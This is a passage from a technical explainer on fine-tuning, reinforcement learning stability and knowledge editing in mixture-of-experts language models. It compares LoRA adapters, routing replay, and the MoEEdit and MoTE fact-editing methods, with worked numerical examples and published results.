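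Lower precision saves a little memory. DeepSeek stored Adam's averages in 16 bits without a noticeable loss of quality, but kept the master copy and the gradients at 32 bits. Zhang and Su (2025) calculate in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* that these formats take 14 bytes per weight, or 9.2 TB for the routed experts.

Developers can also split this data among many processors. In Zhang and Su's example with 1,024 processors, each one works with 6.25 billion weights, 93% of them in the MoE blocks. Each processor would need 81.5 GiB to keep all the data for its weights, but many processors hold duplicates, and dividing the data among them reduces the figure to 9.7 GiB. Neither figure includes the intermediate results that training must also store. Splitting makes full training possible on ordinary AI processors, but it removes only the duplicates, so the developer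 still needs many processors.

### How much text each expert receives

The router in DeepSeek-V3 picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, so an expert processes 1/32 of the tokens on average. When the model trains on 5 million tokens of new text, every attention weight gets a gradient from all 5 million, while the average expert gets a gradient from about 156,000. An expert with a tenth of the average load gets a gradient from fewer than 16,000. The architecture sets the 1/32 average, so better software can't change it.

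Small fine-tuning batches make the gradients even noisier. Late in its original training, DeepSeek-V3 processed 15,360 texts per step, each about 4,000 tokens long, so each expert got roughly 2 million tokens. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, fine-tuned three smaller MoE models with batches of 144 texts. In their mathematics runs with Qwen3-30B-A3B, each text had at most 2,048 tokens, so the average expert got at most about 18,000 tokens per step.

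The uneven load is partly useful, because new text on a narrow subject goes mainly to the experts that need to learn from it. But what an expert learns has no direct effect on tokens that the router sends to other experts, so what the model learns from English text may not carry over to the same question in another language.

Forcing an even load does not solve this. Li and colleagues added the auxiliary loss, which penalizes uneven routing, with coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.1. Average accuracy on the new tasks was 68.5% without the penalty, 68.1% with the weakest version and 58.6% with the strongest. A likely reason is that the penalty pushes tokens away from the experts best suited to them.

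### Adapters for thousands of experts

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) avoids most of the optimizer memory. It freezes the original matrix W and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + (α / r) · B · A

Here α is a constant that scales the change. The rank r is the length of the short vector between A and B, and it limits how complex the change can be. For a matrix of size d × f, the adapter has r × (d + f) trainable weights.

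In DeepSeek-V3, a rank-16 adapter for one matrix of a routed expert has 16 × (7,168 + 2,048) = 147,456 weights. Each expert has three such matrices, so its adapters have 442,368 weights, about 1% as many as the expert itself. Across all 14,848 routed experts, the adapters total 6.6 billion weights, more than many complete language models have. Rank-16 adapters on all the attention matrices total only 106 million.

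| What trains in DeepSeek-V3 | Trainable weights | Memory, including frozen weights |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 671 billion | 10.7 TB |
| All weights except the routed experts | 17 billion | 1.6 TB |
| Rank-16 adapters on the routed experts | 6.6 billion | 1.4 TB |
| Rank-1 adapters on the routed experts | 0.41 billion | 1.3 TB |
| Rank-16 adapters on attention | 0.11 billion | 1.3 TB |

With adapters, frozen weights take up nearly all of the remaining memory. Quantizing the frozen experts to 4.25 bits would reduce the memory they use from 1.3 TB to 0.35 TB. The large number of expert adapters matters more for storage, because at 16 bits per weight, each fine-tuned version of the model adds 13 GB if the adapters are on the experts, compared with 0.2 GB if they are on attention.

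Many of the expert adapters would also get little training. *EPnG* (2026) points out that because the load is so uneven across experts, giving every expert the same adapter uses trainable weights inefficiently.

### Changes that rounding removes

Some models, such as gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4, have experts with 4-bit weights. If a developer changes these weights and stores them in the same format, rounding removes any change smaller than half the distance to the next available value.

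The table shows five weights from an invented block of 32. The largest weight is 0.75 and the block's scale is 1/8, so the available sizes are 0, 0.0625, 0.125, 0.1875, 0.25, 0.375, 0.5 and 0.75.

| Stored weight | Change from training | New weight | Divided by the scale | Rounded | Stored again as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −0.10 | 0.65 | 5.2 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | +0.05 | 0.30 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.25 |
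| 0.0625 | +0.02 | 0.0825 | 0.66 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 0 | +0.03 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.125 | −0.04 | −0.165 | −1.32 | −1.5 | −0.1875 |

Four of the five changes are lost, and the fifth grows from 0.04 to 0.0625. The largest weights are the hardest to change because the available values are furthest apart near them.

The simplest remedy is to leave the adapter separate. The model computes W · x from the 4-bit matrix and adds the adapter's output, which it computes at 16 bits. The adapter's changes aren't rounded away, but the model has to read and multiply the extra matrices for every token. Merging the adapter into the 4-bit weights would avoid that extra work but bring back the rounding problem.

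Another option is stochastic rounding, which chooses between the two nearest values at random and picks the closer one more often. In the third row, it would store 0.125 32% of the time and 0.0625 otherwise. The change is preserved on average over many weights, but each weight has a random error. In their 4-bit training of gpt-oss-20b, Wang and colleagues at AMD used stochastic rounding for gradients but rounded the weights themselves to the nearest value.

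### Why reinforcement learning is unstable

Reinforcement learning makes the tokens of highly scored answers more likely. Most systems use an inference program to generate the answers quickly and a training program to compute gradients from them. Both programs have the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, so their rounding errors differ slightly.

These errors change the token probabilities only a little in a dense model, but in an MoE model they can also change which of two experts with nearly equal scores the router selects. The training program then computes gradients for an expert that wasn't used to generate the answer.

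Such swaps are common. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems, then ran the answers through the training program. About 10% of the routers selected different experts than they had during generation, and 94% of the tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. A token's probability differed by more than a factor of two about ten times as often as in a dense model with 8 billion weights.

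The learning rule is sensitive to such differences. Because one copy of the model writes the answers and another learns from them, the training program multiplies each token's contribution by a ratio, the token's probability in the training copy divided by its probability in the copy that wrote it. The score applies to the whole answer, so the exact correction would be the product of all these ratios. That product varies too wildly to use. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, show that the usual token-by-token correction in effect replaces the product with a sum:

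(1 + δ₁) × (1 + δ₂) × … ≈ 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + …

where δ is the amount by which a token's ratio differs from 1. For an answer of 1,000 tokens with every δ at 0.0001, the product is 1.105 and the sum gives 1.100. With every δ at 0.001, the product is 2.72 and the sum gives only 2.00.

The ratios also move away from 1 because the model changes during training. To save time, developers often generate a large batch of answers and make several updates from it, so the later updates use answers from an older version of the model. By then the router may send a token to different experts, which can change the token's probability far more than the weight updates alone would.

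#### Replaying the recorded routing

The main remedy is to record which experts the inference program used for each token and make the training program use the same ones. Ma's team, from Peking University and Xiaomi, named its version Rollout Routing Replay. The training program still computes its own router scores and uses them to weight the recorded experts, so the router keeps learning. For DeepSeek-V3, the record would hold 464 expert numbers per token, 8 for each of the 58 mixture-of-experts layers.

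Ma and colleagues found that replay halved the difference between the two programs' token probabilities, bringing it almost to the dense model's level. In their training runs with GRPO, a widely used learning method, all five runs without replay collapsed, while the five with replay did not.

| Model and task | Score without replay | Collapse at step | Score with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, instruction-tuned, mathematics, eight updates per batch | 48.8 | 120 | 68.1 |
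| Qwen3, instruction-tuned, mathematics, one update per batch | 62.2 | 60 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3 base model, mathematics, one update per batch | 61.7 | 105 | 70.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, mathematics | 23.6 | 100 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3, software engineering | 31.8 | 90 | 38.6 |

Each mathematics score is the highest that run reached, even if the run collapsed. Replay slowed training by about 3% and used a few gigabytes of ordinary memory per machine.

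The need for replay is less clear when the model makes only one update per batch. Zheng's group at Alibaba found that the token-by-token correction alone then gave the most stable training, and that replay became essential only with several updates. Ma's team tested a similar correction, with the ratio capped at 2, in two single-update runs. The run that started from the base model finished without collapsing, only 1.5 points behind replay, but the one that started from an instruction-tuned model collapsed at step 105. Both teams used models with about 30 billion parameters, so size can't explain the disagreement.

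Zheng and colleagues also describe a drawback of replay. It trains the model with experts that its router might no longer choose, so the trained model differs slightly from the one that will run later. An older form of replay reuses the choices the training program made before the updates. This leaves the first update of each batch undistorted but does not correct differences between the two programs. *PR2* (2026) adds that replay may keep gradients from reaching experts that the updated router is about to start using.

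Other methods try to make training less sensitive to routing. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) uses one correction ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token, and presents this as a fundamental solution that makes replay unnecessary. In Ma's test with eight updates per batch, the method prevented a collapse, but adding replay still raised the score from 66.8 to 69.0. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) instead gives less weight to tokens whose routing has shifted, down to a set minimum. Minimum weights of 0.5 and 0.8 worked about equally well, but a minimum of 0.2 suppressed too much of the learning signal.

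Replay is now a component of newer methods. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the choice of experts while the model writes its answers, then replays those choices so that training updates the experts that produced each answer. Research on the underlying problem continues, and *Router Drift Control* (October 2026) proposes another way to limit the damage.

### How well cheaper retraining works

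Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the cheaper options. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and gpt-oss-20b for two tasks: solving mathematics problems, which the models could already do fairly well, and classifying users' requests by intent, which the models did poorly. They then measured how much general ability the models had lost, using exam questions (MMLU-Pro) and a test of following instructions (IFEval).

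The table gives averages over the three models and both tasks. The last two columns show the change in percentage points from the original model. In the "side branch" rows, the adapter in each layer is a single pair of small matrices beside the whole group of experts. It runs on every token and adds its output to theirs.

| What trains | Routed experts | Task accuracy | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
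| Adapters on attention | frozen | 61.7% | −10.4 | −7.9 |
| Side branch | frozen | 68.6% | −3.3 | −3.6 |
| Side branch and attention | frozen | 67.0% | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| Side branch and router | frozen | 68.1% | −2.0 | −3.6 |
| Rank-1 adapters on every expert, and router | changed | 68.5% | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Rank-2 adapters on every expert, and router | changed | 69.1% | −0.9 | −3.4 |

The side branch leaves every routed expert unchanged, although Li and colleagues label it as adapting "experts" and recommend training the experts by default. Its seven-point advantage over attention adapters therefore shows that adding trainable weights beside the feed-forward blocks helps, but not that the routed experts have to change.

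Changing the routed experts made little difference to accuracy on the new tasks. Rank-1 adapters on every expert scored 68.5%, about the same as the side branch. A second test of the side branch with a router adapter, apparently with the same settings, scored 68.4% instead of 68.1%, so differences this small are within the noise.

The expert adapters were better at preserving what the model could already do, although that advantage is also uncertain. In the second test, the side branch lost only 0.5 points on MMLU-Pro instead of 2.0. A separate experiment with Qwen3 supports the advantage more clearly. It used an existing method that selects small adapters from a pool for each token, but moved the adapters from beside the experts into the experts' own matrices. Accuracy fell from 60.0% to 55.8% in mathematics and from 84.0% to 81.8% in intent classification, but the models kept more of their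 general abilities. After the intent training, the IFEval score was 36.0% with the adapters inside the experts and 18.1% with them outside.

The researchers' explanation is that an adapter inside an expert reuses what the expert has already learned. Take a rank-1 change to the up matrix, with a and b as its two trained vectors. The expert's output changes by

(b · x) × down · ( a × SiLU(gate · x) )

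A rank-1 adapter inside an expert trains only two vectors, but its effect on the output also depends on the frozen gate and down matrices, so it varies with the token in a complex way. Outside the expert, a rank-1 adapter could only add more or less of one fixed vector. On artificial inputs, the rank-1 adapters inside the experts changed a layer's output in about 66 independent directions on average, compared with about 23 for the rank-256 side branch. The two had nearly the same task accuracy, so this variety can't be what determines it.

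Freezing the routed experts therefore lowered accuracy when only attention could be trained, but not when the model had a trainable side branch. Both tasks teach a skill or a set of labels, but neither requires the model to memorize many new facts. The result may be different for facts, since much of what a model needs to recall them is in its routed experts. The study also did not include a run that trained all weights, so it cannot show how much accuracy adapters lose compared with full fine-tuning.

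#### Training only selected experts

A developer could also train only the experts that matter for a task, an approach Zihan Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024 as expert-specialized fine-tuning. Li's team tested a newer variant, DAS-LoRA. It compares routing on the task's text with routing on general text, then puts adapters on the experts that are particularly active for the task. In Qwen3 and Gemma, it put rank-32 adapters on 8 of the 128 experts in each layer.

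DAS-LoRA scored 64.8%, nearly four points below rank-1 adapters on all experts, even though it had about twice as many trainable weights in the experts. Choosing experts by routing counts may have left out some that the task depends on. The result does not show how well the 2024 method works, because that method trains the chosen experts' own weights instead of adapters.

Training all the experts and the router in the last layer while freezing everything else worked much worse, with an accuracy of only 39.4%.

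#### Freezing the router

Training the router takes little compute, but there is little evidence that it improves fine-tuning. Adding a router adapter to the side branch changed accuracy from 68.6% to 68.1%, and from 64.8% to 64.9% in a larger set-up that also adapted attention.

Freezing the router also prevents training from lowering the loss by sending tokens to different experts without correcting the ones that caused the errors. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed this problem in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*.

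Routing can change even when the router is frozen. The router's scores depend on the vector it receives, and that vector changes when training alters the attention or the experts in earlier layers. Freezing the router also does not prevent the mismatch in reinforcement learning, because the inference and training programs can select different experts even when all their weights are identical.

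## How can one fact be corrected across many experts?

Knowledge editing lets a developer correct one outdated fact without training the model on new text. It calculates a change to selected weights so that the model gives the new answer and otherwise behaves as before. In an MoE layer, the calculation has to divide this change among several experts, because the layer adds up their outputs.

MoEEdit, apparently the first method designed to correct facts across many experts, appeared in February 2026 and had a 99% success rate on 1,000 edited facts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. MoTE, from May 2026, does part of the calculation in about a sixth of the time, but its edits are slightly worse. The evidence for both comes from short factual prompts and fairly small models.

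### Editing a dense model

Both methods extend MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced for dense models. MEMIT represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Michael Jordan", "plays the sport of" and "basketball". MEMIT changes the object to "baseball" in four steps.

1. It runs the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and works at the last token of the subject. Causal tracing had suggested that certain feed-forward blocks recall the fact at this position. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, these are the blocks in layers 3 to 8.
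2. It keeps all weights fixed and searches for a vector that makes the model predict "baseball" when added to the running vector after layer 8. It does this with various random texts in front of the prompt, so that the edit also works in other contexts.
3. It records the block's inner vector at this position (the key) and calculates the output that the block should produce from it (the value).
4. It calculates a change Δ to the down matrix W that turns the key into the new value.

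Later papers write the fourth step as a search for the Δ that minimizes

Σ ‖(W + Δ) k₁ − v₁‖² + Σ ‖Δ k₀‖² + λ ‖Δ‖²

The first term is the error on the new facts, with keys k₁ and target values v₁. The second is the unwanted change in the block's output for other keys, k₀, which MEMIT samples from ordinary text. The last term keeps the whole change small. MEMIT's original objective omits this last term and instead gives the preserved keys a large weight, typically 15,000. MEMIT's predecessor, ROME, required an exact match for the new value. MEMIT only minimizes the error, which lets it solve for many facts at once, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains.

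In an invented example, a block has two inner positions and a single output number. An old fact has the key (1, 0), and a new fact has the key (1, 1). The output for the new fact should rise by 2. With λ at 0.1 and no preservation term, the best change is (0.95, 0.95), which raises the output by 1.90 for the new fact and 0.95 for the old one. With all three terms, the best change is (0.15, 1.68), which is mostly in the position that the old fact does not use. This raises the output by 1.83 for the new fact and 0.15 for the old one.

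MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, it edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the necessary shift. It then runs the model again, measures how much of the shift is still missing, and edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of that. It continues this way until layer 8 supplies the remainder.

Researchers usually test edits on COUNTERFACT, a set of false statements, such as that Google owns Bing Videos. They report three scores:

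- Efficacy is the share of edited prompts for which the model rates the new answer as more probable than the old one.
- Generalization is the same share for rephrased prompts.
- Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects, such as the owner of OneDrive, for which the model still prefers the true answer.

After making 10,000 edits to GPT-J, Meng and colleagues measured 98.9% efficacy, 88.6% generalization and 73.7% specificity, down from 83.5% before editing. An edit can count as a success even if the model gives some unrelated answer a higher probability than both the old and new answers. ZsRE, a set of questions such as "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?", is stricter because the new answer must be the model's most probable one.

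### The objective for many experts

In an MoE layer, each expert n has its own down matrix Wₙ, its own key kₙ for the same token, and a router weight gₙ, which is zero if the router did not select it. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, put these into the same kind of objective:

Σ ‖Σₙ gₙ (Wₙ + Δₙ) kₙ − v‖² + Σ ‖Σₙ gₙ Δₙ kₙ‖² + λ Σₙ ‖Δₙ‖²

The first sum runs over the new facts and the second over the examples to preserve. The target v now applies to the experts' combined output, and the method has to find a change Δₙ for every expert. Gu and colleagues name three difficulties.

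The most obvious one is cost. Applying a dense method to every expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would mean doing the work 128 times per layer.

The experts are also coupled, because the layer's output is a weighted sum of theirs. Suppose that output has to rise by 1, and the router gives two experts weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If each expert's change were calculated as though the other stayed the same, each would supply the full amount and the output would rise by 2. Changing only one expert is risky too, because the router may not select it when the question is rephrased.

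Finally, an edit can shift the routing in later layers, as fine-tuning can. The model may then recall unrelated facts less reliably, even though the experts that hold them haven't changed.

#### The size of the joint problem

Qwen3-30B-A3B has a hidden size of 2,048 and an expert width of 768. At those sizes, its 6,144 experts would hold 29 billion weights, which fits the 58 GB they take up at 16 bits. Each row of an expert's down matrix has 768 weights, so for one number in the layer's output, the calculation has to solve for 128 × 768 = 98,304 changes across the layer's 128 experts. For all 2,048 numbers, it has to solve for 201 million.

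Solving for all experts at once requires inverting a matrix with 98,304 rows and columns. At 32 bits per entry, the matrix takes up 39 GB, and inverting it once takes on the order of 10¹⁵ operations. Gu and colleagues count a separate inversion for each of the 2,048 output rows and say that solving directly would take too much computation. But in their derivation all rows share the same matrix, so one inversion per layer and batch of facts would be enough. That is still a large calculation, but 2,048 times smaller than their estimate.

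### Protecting other facts with a projection

To preserve the model's behavior on other text, MoEEdit restricts each change, before solving for it, to directions that other text hardly uses. It adapts this technique from AlphaEdit, an editing method for dense models.

The program first collects keys from 100,000 samples. For each expert, it uses an eigendecomposition to find the directions in which these keys vary and how strongly they vary along each one. It keeps only the directions with a strength below 0.02 and uses them to build a projection matrix Pₙ, which removes every other component from a vector. The solver can choose any Δ̂ₙ, and the change made to the expert is Δₙ = Δ̂ₙ Pₙ.

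In the two-position example, the old fact uses only the first position, so the projection shortens the new fact's key from (1, 1) to (0, 1). The best change becomes (0, 1.82), which raises the output for the new fact by 1.82 and leaves the output for the old one unchanged.

A real expert leaves less room for a correction. If each sample is one token and the load is even, the average expert in Qwen3 receives 6,250 of the 100,000 keys. That many keys will use nearly all of the 768 directions at least slightly, so the method needs a threshold above zero. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only text that resembles the samples.

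The projection also limits the routing shift. If the edited layer gives the same output as before on a preserved prompt, the next router receives the same vector and picks the same experts. Routing can still shift on prompts about the edited facts, because the edit has to change the layer's output for them.

### Solving for one expert at a time

To avoid the large matrix, MoEEdit calculates the change for one expert at a time while keeping the others fixed. It goes through the experts in random order and skips those that none of the current facts use. For each expert, it calculates how much of the target remains after the other experts' contributions, then solves a least-squares problem with a 768-by-768 matrix. It repeats the whole pass several times. The inversions in one pass over 128 experts take about 16,000 times fewer operations than the inversion in the joint solution.

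The table shows this for the two experts with weights 0.6 and 0.4, a target of 1, and λ = 0.1. Both keys are 1, so the change to each expert is a single number.

| | Change to expert 1 | Change to expert 2 | Rise in the layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pass 1 | 1.30 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| After pass 2 | 1.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| After pass 4 | 1.01 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Exact joint solution | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.84 |

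At first, expert 1 receives too much of the correction, and later passes shift some of it to expert 2. The penalty on large changes keeps the output below 1. Gu and colleagues used 4 passes for Qwen3 and 10 for gpt-oss-20b, and found little improvement beyond 6 to 10.

### Results after 1,000 edits

Gu and colleagues edited 1,000 facts in batches of 50, applying each batch on top of the previous ones. In Qwen3 they changed the experts in layers 3 to 7, and in gpt-oss-20b only those in layer 5. The table gives the COUNTERFACT scores in percent. UnKE, which the team adapted, is an editing method for dense models.

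| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Unedited | 13.3 | 15.1 | 84.5 |
| | Fine-tuning | 80.7 | 64.0 | 41.4 |
| | UnKE | 89.3 | 82.9 | 48.2 |
| | MoEEdit | 99.3 | 94.1 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Unedited | 11.8 | 14.7 | 84.5 |
| | Fine-tuning | 83.4 | 58.4 | 55.7 |
| | UnKE | 78.0 | 44.4 | 73.9 |
| | MoEEdit | 95.9 | 44.1 | 81.1 |

On Qwen3, MoEEdit scored best on every measure and lost only 3.5 points of specificity. On gpt-oss-20b, the edited model still favoured the old answer for more than half of the rephrased prompts. Plain fine-tuning generalized better than MoEEdit there by 14 points, a gap the team calls slight.

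One possible reason is that COUNTERFACT's rephrased prompts may begin with an unrelated sentence, which could cause the routers to choose experts that the edit hardly changed. On ZsRE, where the rephrased questions stay closer to the originals, the gap between efficacy and generalization on gpt-oss-20b was much smaller (81.7% versus 68.4%). The team did not test this explanation.

The comparison with fine-tuning is weak evidence for MoEEdit's lead. On ZsRE, fine-tuning lowered Qwen3's accuracy on the edited facts from 41.3% to 6.4%, so it must have damaged the model. Better settings might have prevented this. In *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning a different MoE model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, reached 76.7% on the same dataset.

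The same study tested MoEEdit independently. After 2,000 COUNTERFACT edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite, efficacy was again 99.1%, but generalization was 67.1%, and specificity fell from 86.8% to 63.5%. MoEEdit's high efficacy carried over to a third model, but its protection of similar facts did not. Cai's team made twice as many edits as Gu's, which may account for part of the loss.

### How far the routing shifts

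Gu and colleagues measured routing similarity, the number of experts a router selects both before and after the edits, divided by the number it selects before or after them. A router in Qwen3 selects 8 experts for each token. If m of them stay the same, the two selections contain 16 − m different experts, so the similarity is m / (16 − m). For example, if seven of the eight stay the same, the similarity is 7/9, or 78%.

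The table gives approximate numbers of experts, calculated from the team's averages for layers 11 to 40 on the edited facts. The results on untouched facts were nearly identical.

| Method | Routing similarity | Experts kept, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 27% | 3.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each change | 51% | 5.4 |
| MoEEdit without projection | 73% | 6.8 |
| MoEEdit | 88% | 7.5 |

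With MoEEdit, about 15 of a token's 240 expert selections over these 30 layers still change. Gu and colleagues expect the changes to involve mostly experts with low router weights, which contribute little to the output.

The team calls the projection critical for stable routing, but it accounts for only 0.7 of the 4.1-expert difference between MoEEdit and fine-tuning. The rest must come from other features of the method, such as the precise target vectors and the penalty on large changes, or from poor settings in the fine-tuning runs.

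### Inverting a much smaller matrix

MoTE, by Maksimov and colleagues, solves for all experts jointly without the large matrix. It uses the Woodbury identity, an old result in linear algebra that can replace the inversion of a large matrix with that of a small one. The exact solution for all experts is

Δ̂ = R (ΨᵀΨ + λI)⁻¹ Ψᵀ

Here Ψ has one column per fact. Each column lists the projected keys of all 128 experts, multiplied by their router weights, with zeros for experts that the router did not select. Each column of R is the gap between the layer's current output and the target for that fact. The matrix in brackets has one row and one column per fact, so with a batch of 50 facts it is 50 × 50, however many experts the layer has.

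The two-expert example has only one fact, whose column in Ψ is (0.6, 0.4), so the matrix is a single number, 0.6² + 0.4² + 0.1 = 0.62. Dividing 0.6 and 0.4 by this number gives 0.97 and 0.65, the exact solution that MoEEdit's passes only approach.

| Method | Matrix to invert for Qwen3 |
|---|---|
| Joint solution, direct | 98,304 × 98,304 |
| One expert at a time | 768 × 768, for each expert in each pass |
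| Joint solution with the Woodbury identity, 50 facts | 50 × 50 |

The saving depends on the projection. If the objective still had its preservation term, each of the 100,000 samples would need its own row, and the small matrix would become larger than the original one. Its size also grows with the number of facts, and Maksimov's team warns that batches far above 1,000 become computationally demanding.

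#### A shortcut and its repair

MoTE also saves time because it doesn't run the model again for every layer it edits, as MEMIT and MoEEdit do. It calculates a solution only for the last edited layer and reuses it in the others at reduced strength. In Qwen3, layer 7 gets the full solution, layer 6 half of it, and layer 3 a fifth.

This combination alone generalized poorly, scoring 69.7% on Qwen3. Maksimov and colleagues suspected that the solution treats the experts as unrelated, although they trained together and share much structure. They therefore added a Tucker decomposition, which describes a three-dimensional block of numbers with three sets of patterns and a small core that combines them. Here the block contains the down matrices of all experts in a layer, and its dimensions are the experts, the output positions and the inner positions. The program extracts the patterns once from the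 existing weights and then solves only for the core, so every edit must combine patterns that the layer already uses.

This raised generalization on Qwen3 to 82.6% but lowered specificity from 83.7% to 79.6%. On gpt-oss-20b, it raised efficacy from 89.3% to 94.6% but lowered generalization from 40.6% to 37.6%.

Two other parts of MoTE were essential. Without the projection, all of its scores on Qwen3 dropped to about 49%, roughly what choosing at random between the old and new answers would give. Without rescaling the patterns to match the keys that the experts receive, efficacy fell from 97.0% to 63.5%.

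### Where the time went

Maksimov and colleagues timed 1,000 COUNTERFACT edits to Qwen3 with four versions of the calculation.

| Version | Time | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoEEdit | 477 s | 97.9 | 86.5 | 83.5 |
| MoEEdit's solver, last layer only, solution reused | 105 s | 83.5 | 69.8 | 83.6 |
| Woodbury identity, solution reused | 82 s | 94.8 | 69.7 | 83.7 |
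| MoTE (with the Tucker structure) | 77 s | 97.0 | 82.6 | 79.6 |

Reusing one layer's solution accounts for 372 of the 400 seconds saved, and the Woodbury identity for only 23. The identity matters more when there are more experts. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 256 per layer, it saved 87 of 605 seconds. MoTE lost more quality on that model, with generalization of 68.4% compared with 78.6% for MoEEdit.

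These times exclude the search for the target vectors, which both methods need. In MEMIT's test with 10,000 facts on GPT-J, this search took 6.54 of the 7.44 hours, or about 2.4 seconds per fact. If it took as long per fact on Qwen3, 1,000 facts would need 39 minutes, and MoTE would shorten the whole job only from 47 to 41 minutes. But MEMIT's test ran the searches one after another. Running them in parallel would make the rest of the calculation a larger share of the total time.

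The computation spent on the huge matrix thus came entirely from the choice of algorithm, since the Woodbury identity gives the exact joint solution with a tiny matrix. Rerunning the model for each layer is also a choice, but attempts to avoid it have so far made the edits worse. The architecture itself, however, spreads the facts over many experts, so the edits must change many matrices. If routing is even, a batch of 50 facts reaches about 123 of the 128 experts in a layer. After 1,000 edits, the developer has changed nearly all 640 down matrices in layers 3 to 7, which together hold a billion weights, or 2 GB at 16 bits.

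MoTE's routing is also less stable than MoEEdit's. Its similarity on the edited facts in Qwen3 averages 68%, which means the router keeps about 6.5 of 8 experts. Maksimov and colleagues think the Tucker structure is the most likely cause.

#### Why the two papers' scores differ

Maksimov's team reran MoEEdit and mostly got lower scores than Gu's team. On ZsRE, for example, efficacy was 75.3% instead of 84.5% for Qwen3 and 68.4% instead of 81.7% for gpt-oss-20b.

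| COUNTERFACT result for MoEEdit | Gu and colleagues | Rerun by Maksimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, efficacy | 99.3 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3, generalization | 94.1 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3, specificity | 81.0 | 83.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b, efficacy | 95.9 | 96.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, generalization | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, specificity | 81.1 | 80.9 |

The set-ups differed. Maksimov and colleagues name a later release of Qwen3, and they edited three layers of gpt-oss-20b instead of one. MoTE's generalization score on Qwen3 is 3.9 points below MoEEdit's in Maksimov's replication, but 11.5 points below the figure Gu originally reported. For these two models, the unedited versions and the older methods have identical scores in both papers, to the last digit, so Maksimov's team probably copied those scores and replicated only the MoEEdit results.

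### What the tests leave out

Gu's and Maksimov's teams edited models with 20 to 35 billion parameters. The Woodbury matrix would stay just as small in a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but nobody has shown that the edits would work as well there. Neither team measured general abilities, such as mathematics or programming, after the edits.

Both teams also kept the weights at 16 bits, although OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b with 4-bit experts. Rounding the edited experts back to 4 bits could erase the smaller changes, and it would add errors in the directions that the projection is meant to protect.

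Short prompts test only a small part of what it means to know a fact. Meng and colleagues point out that their method must edit "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" separately. Results on dense models suggest that edits often fail when the model has to apply the new fact. *Moir* (2026) reports an efficacy of 0.91, a generalization of 0.52 and a portability of only 0.29 after 2,000 MEMIT edits to the dense model Qwen3-8B. Portability usually measures whether a model can use the new fact to answer related questions.

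Making many edits in a row is another risk. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) applied up to 20,000 edits to several dense models in its standard tests. Scores for MEMIT, AlphaEdit and fine-tuning fell quickly, often to near zero. The tests of MoEEdit and MoTE described here used fewer edits. Maksimov's team made 1,000 edits per dataset, while Cai's team tested MoEEdit with 2,000 edits on each of two datasets and the edits from 3,000 cases on a third.

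### Leaving the experts unchanged

An external edit memory stores corrections outside the model's original weights. SERAC keeps them in a cache and sends questions about the edited facts through a separate set of parameters. IKE puts worked examples of the new fact into the prompt. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) describes WISE as adding a side memory for edits next to the main memory, which holds the pretrained knowledge. LEMoE has experts of its own, in a module added beside a frozen model.

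These methods avoid most of the difficulties of editing experts. The number of experts doesn't affect the calculation, 4-bit weights stay unchanged, and a developer can undo a correction by deleting it. If the memory stays inactive on an unrelated question, the routing doesn't change either.

A system that keeps corrections in an external memory must recognize which questions each correction applies to. If it misses one, the model gives the old answer. Because that answer is still in the weights, external memories are unsuitable for removing knowledge. They can also be limited in how many corrections they handle. Meng and colleagues note that SERAC's developers had demonstrated it with at most 75 edits. The published tests of MoEEdit and MoTE do not include any external memory, so it is unclear which approach works better for MoE models.

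EngramEdit is a compromise between the two approaches. It changes the model's own weights, but only in an n-gram embedding, a table of vectors for short token sequences that some recent models have alongside their experts. It changes the vectors for sequences that end at the last token of the subject's name. The wording before the name affects which vectors these are, so the method first has the model rephrase the fact in several ways, then solves for all the affected vectors together. It penalizes changes to the vectors for short or common sequences, since many other texts use them too.

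Cai and colleagues compared it with MoEEdit after 2,000 COUNTERFACT edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| MoEEdit | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuning of the vectors for the subject | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
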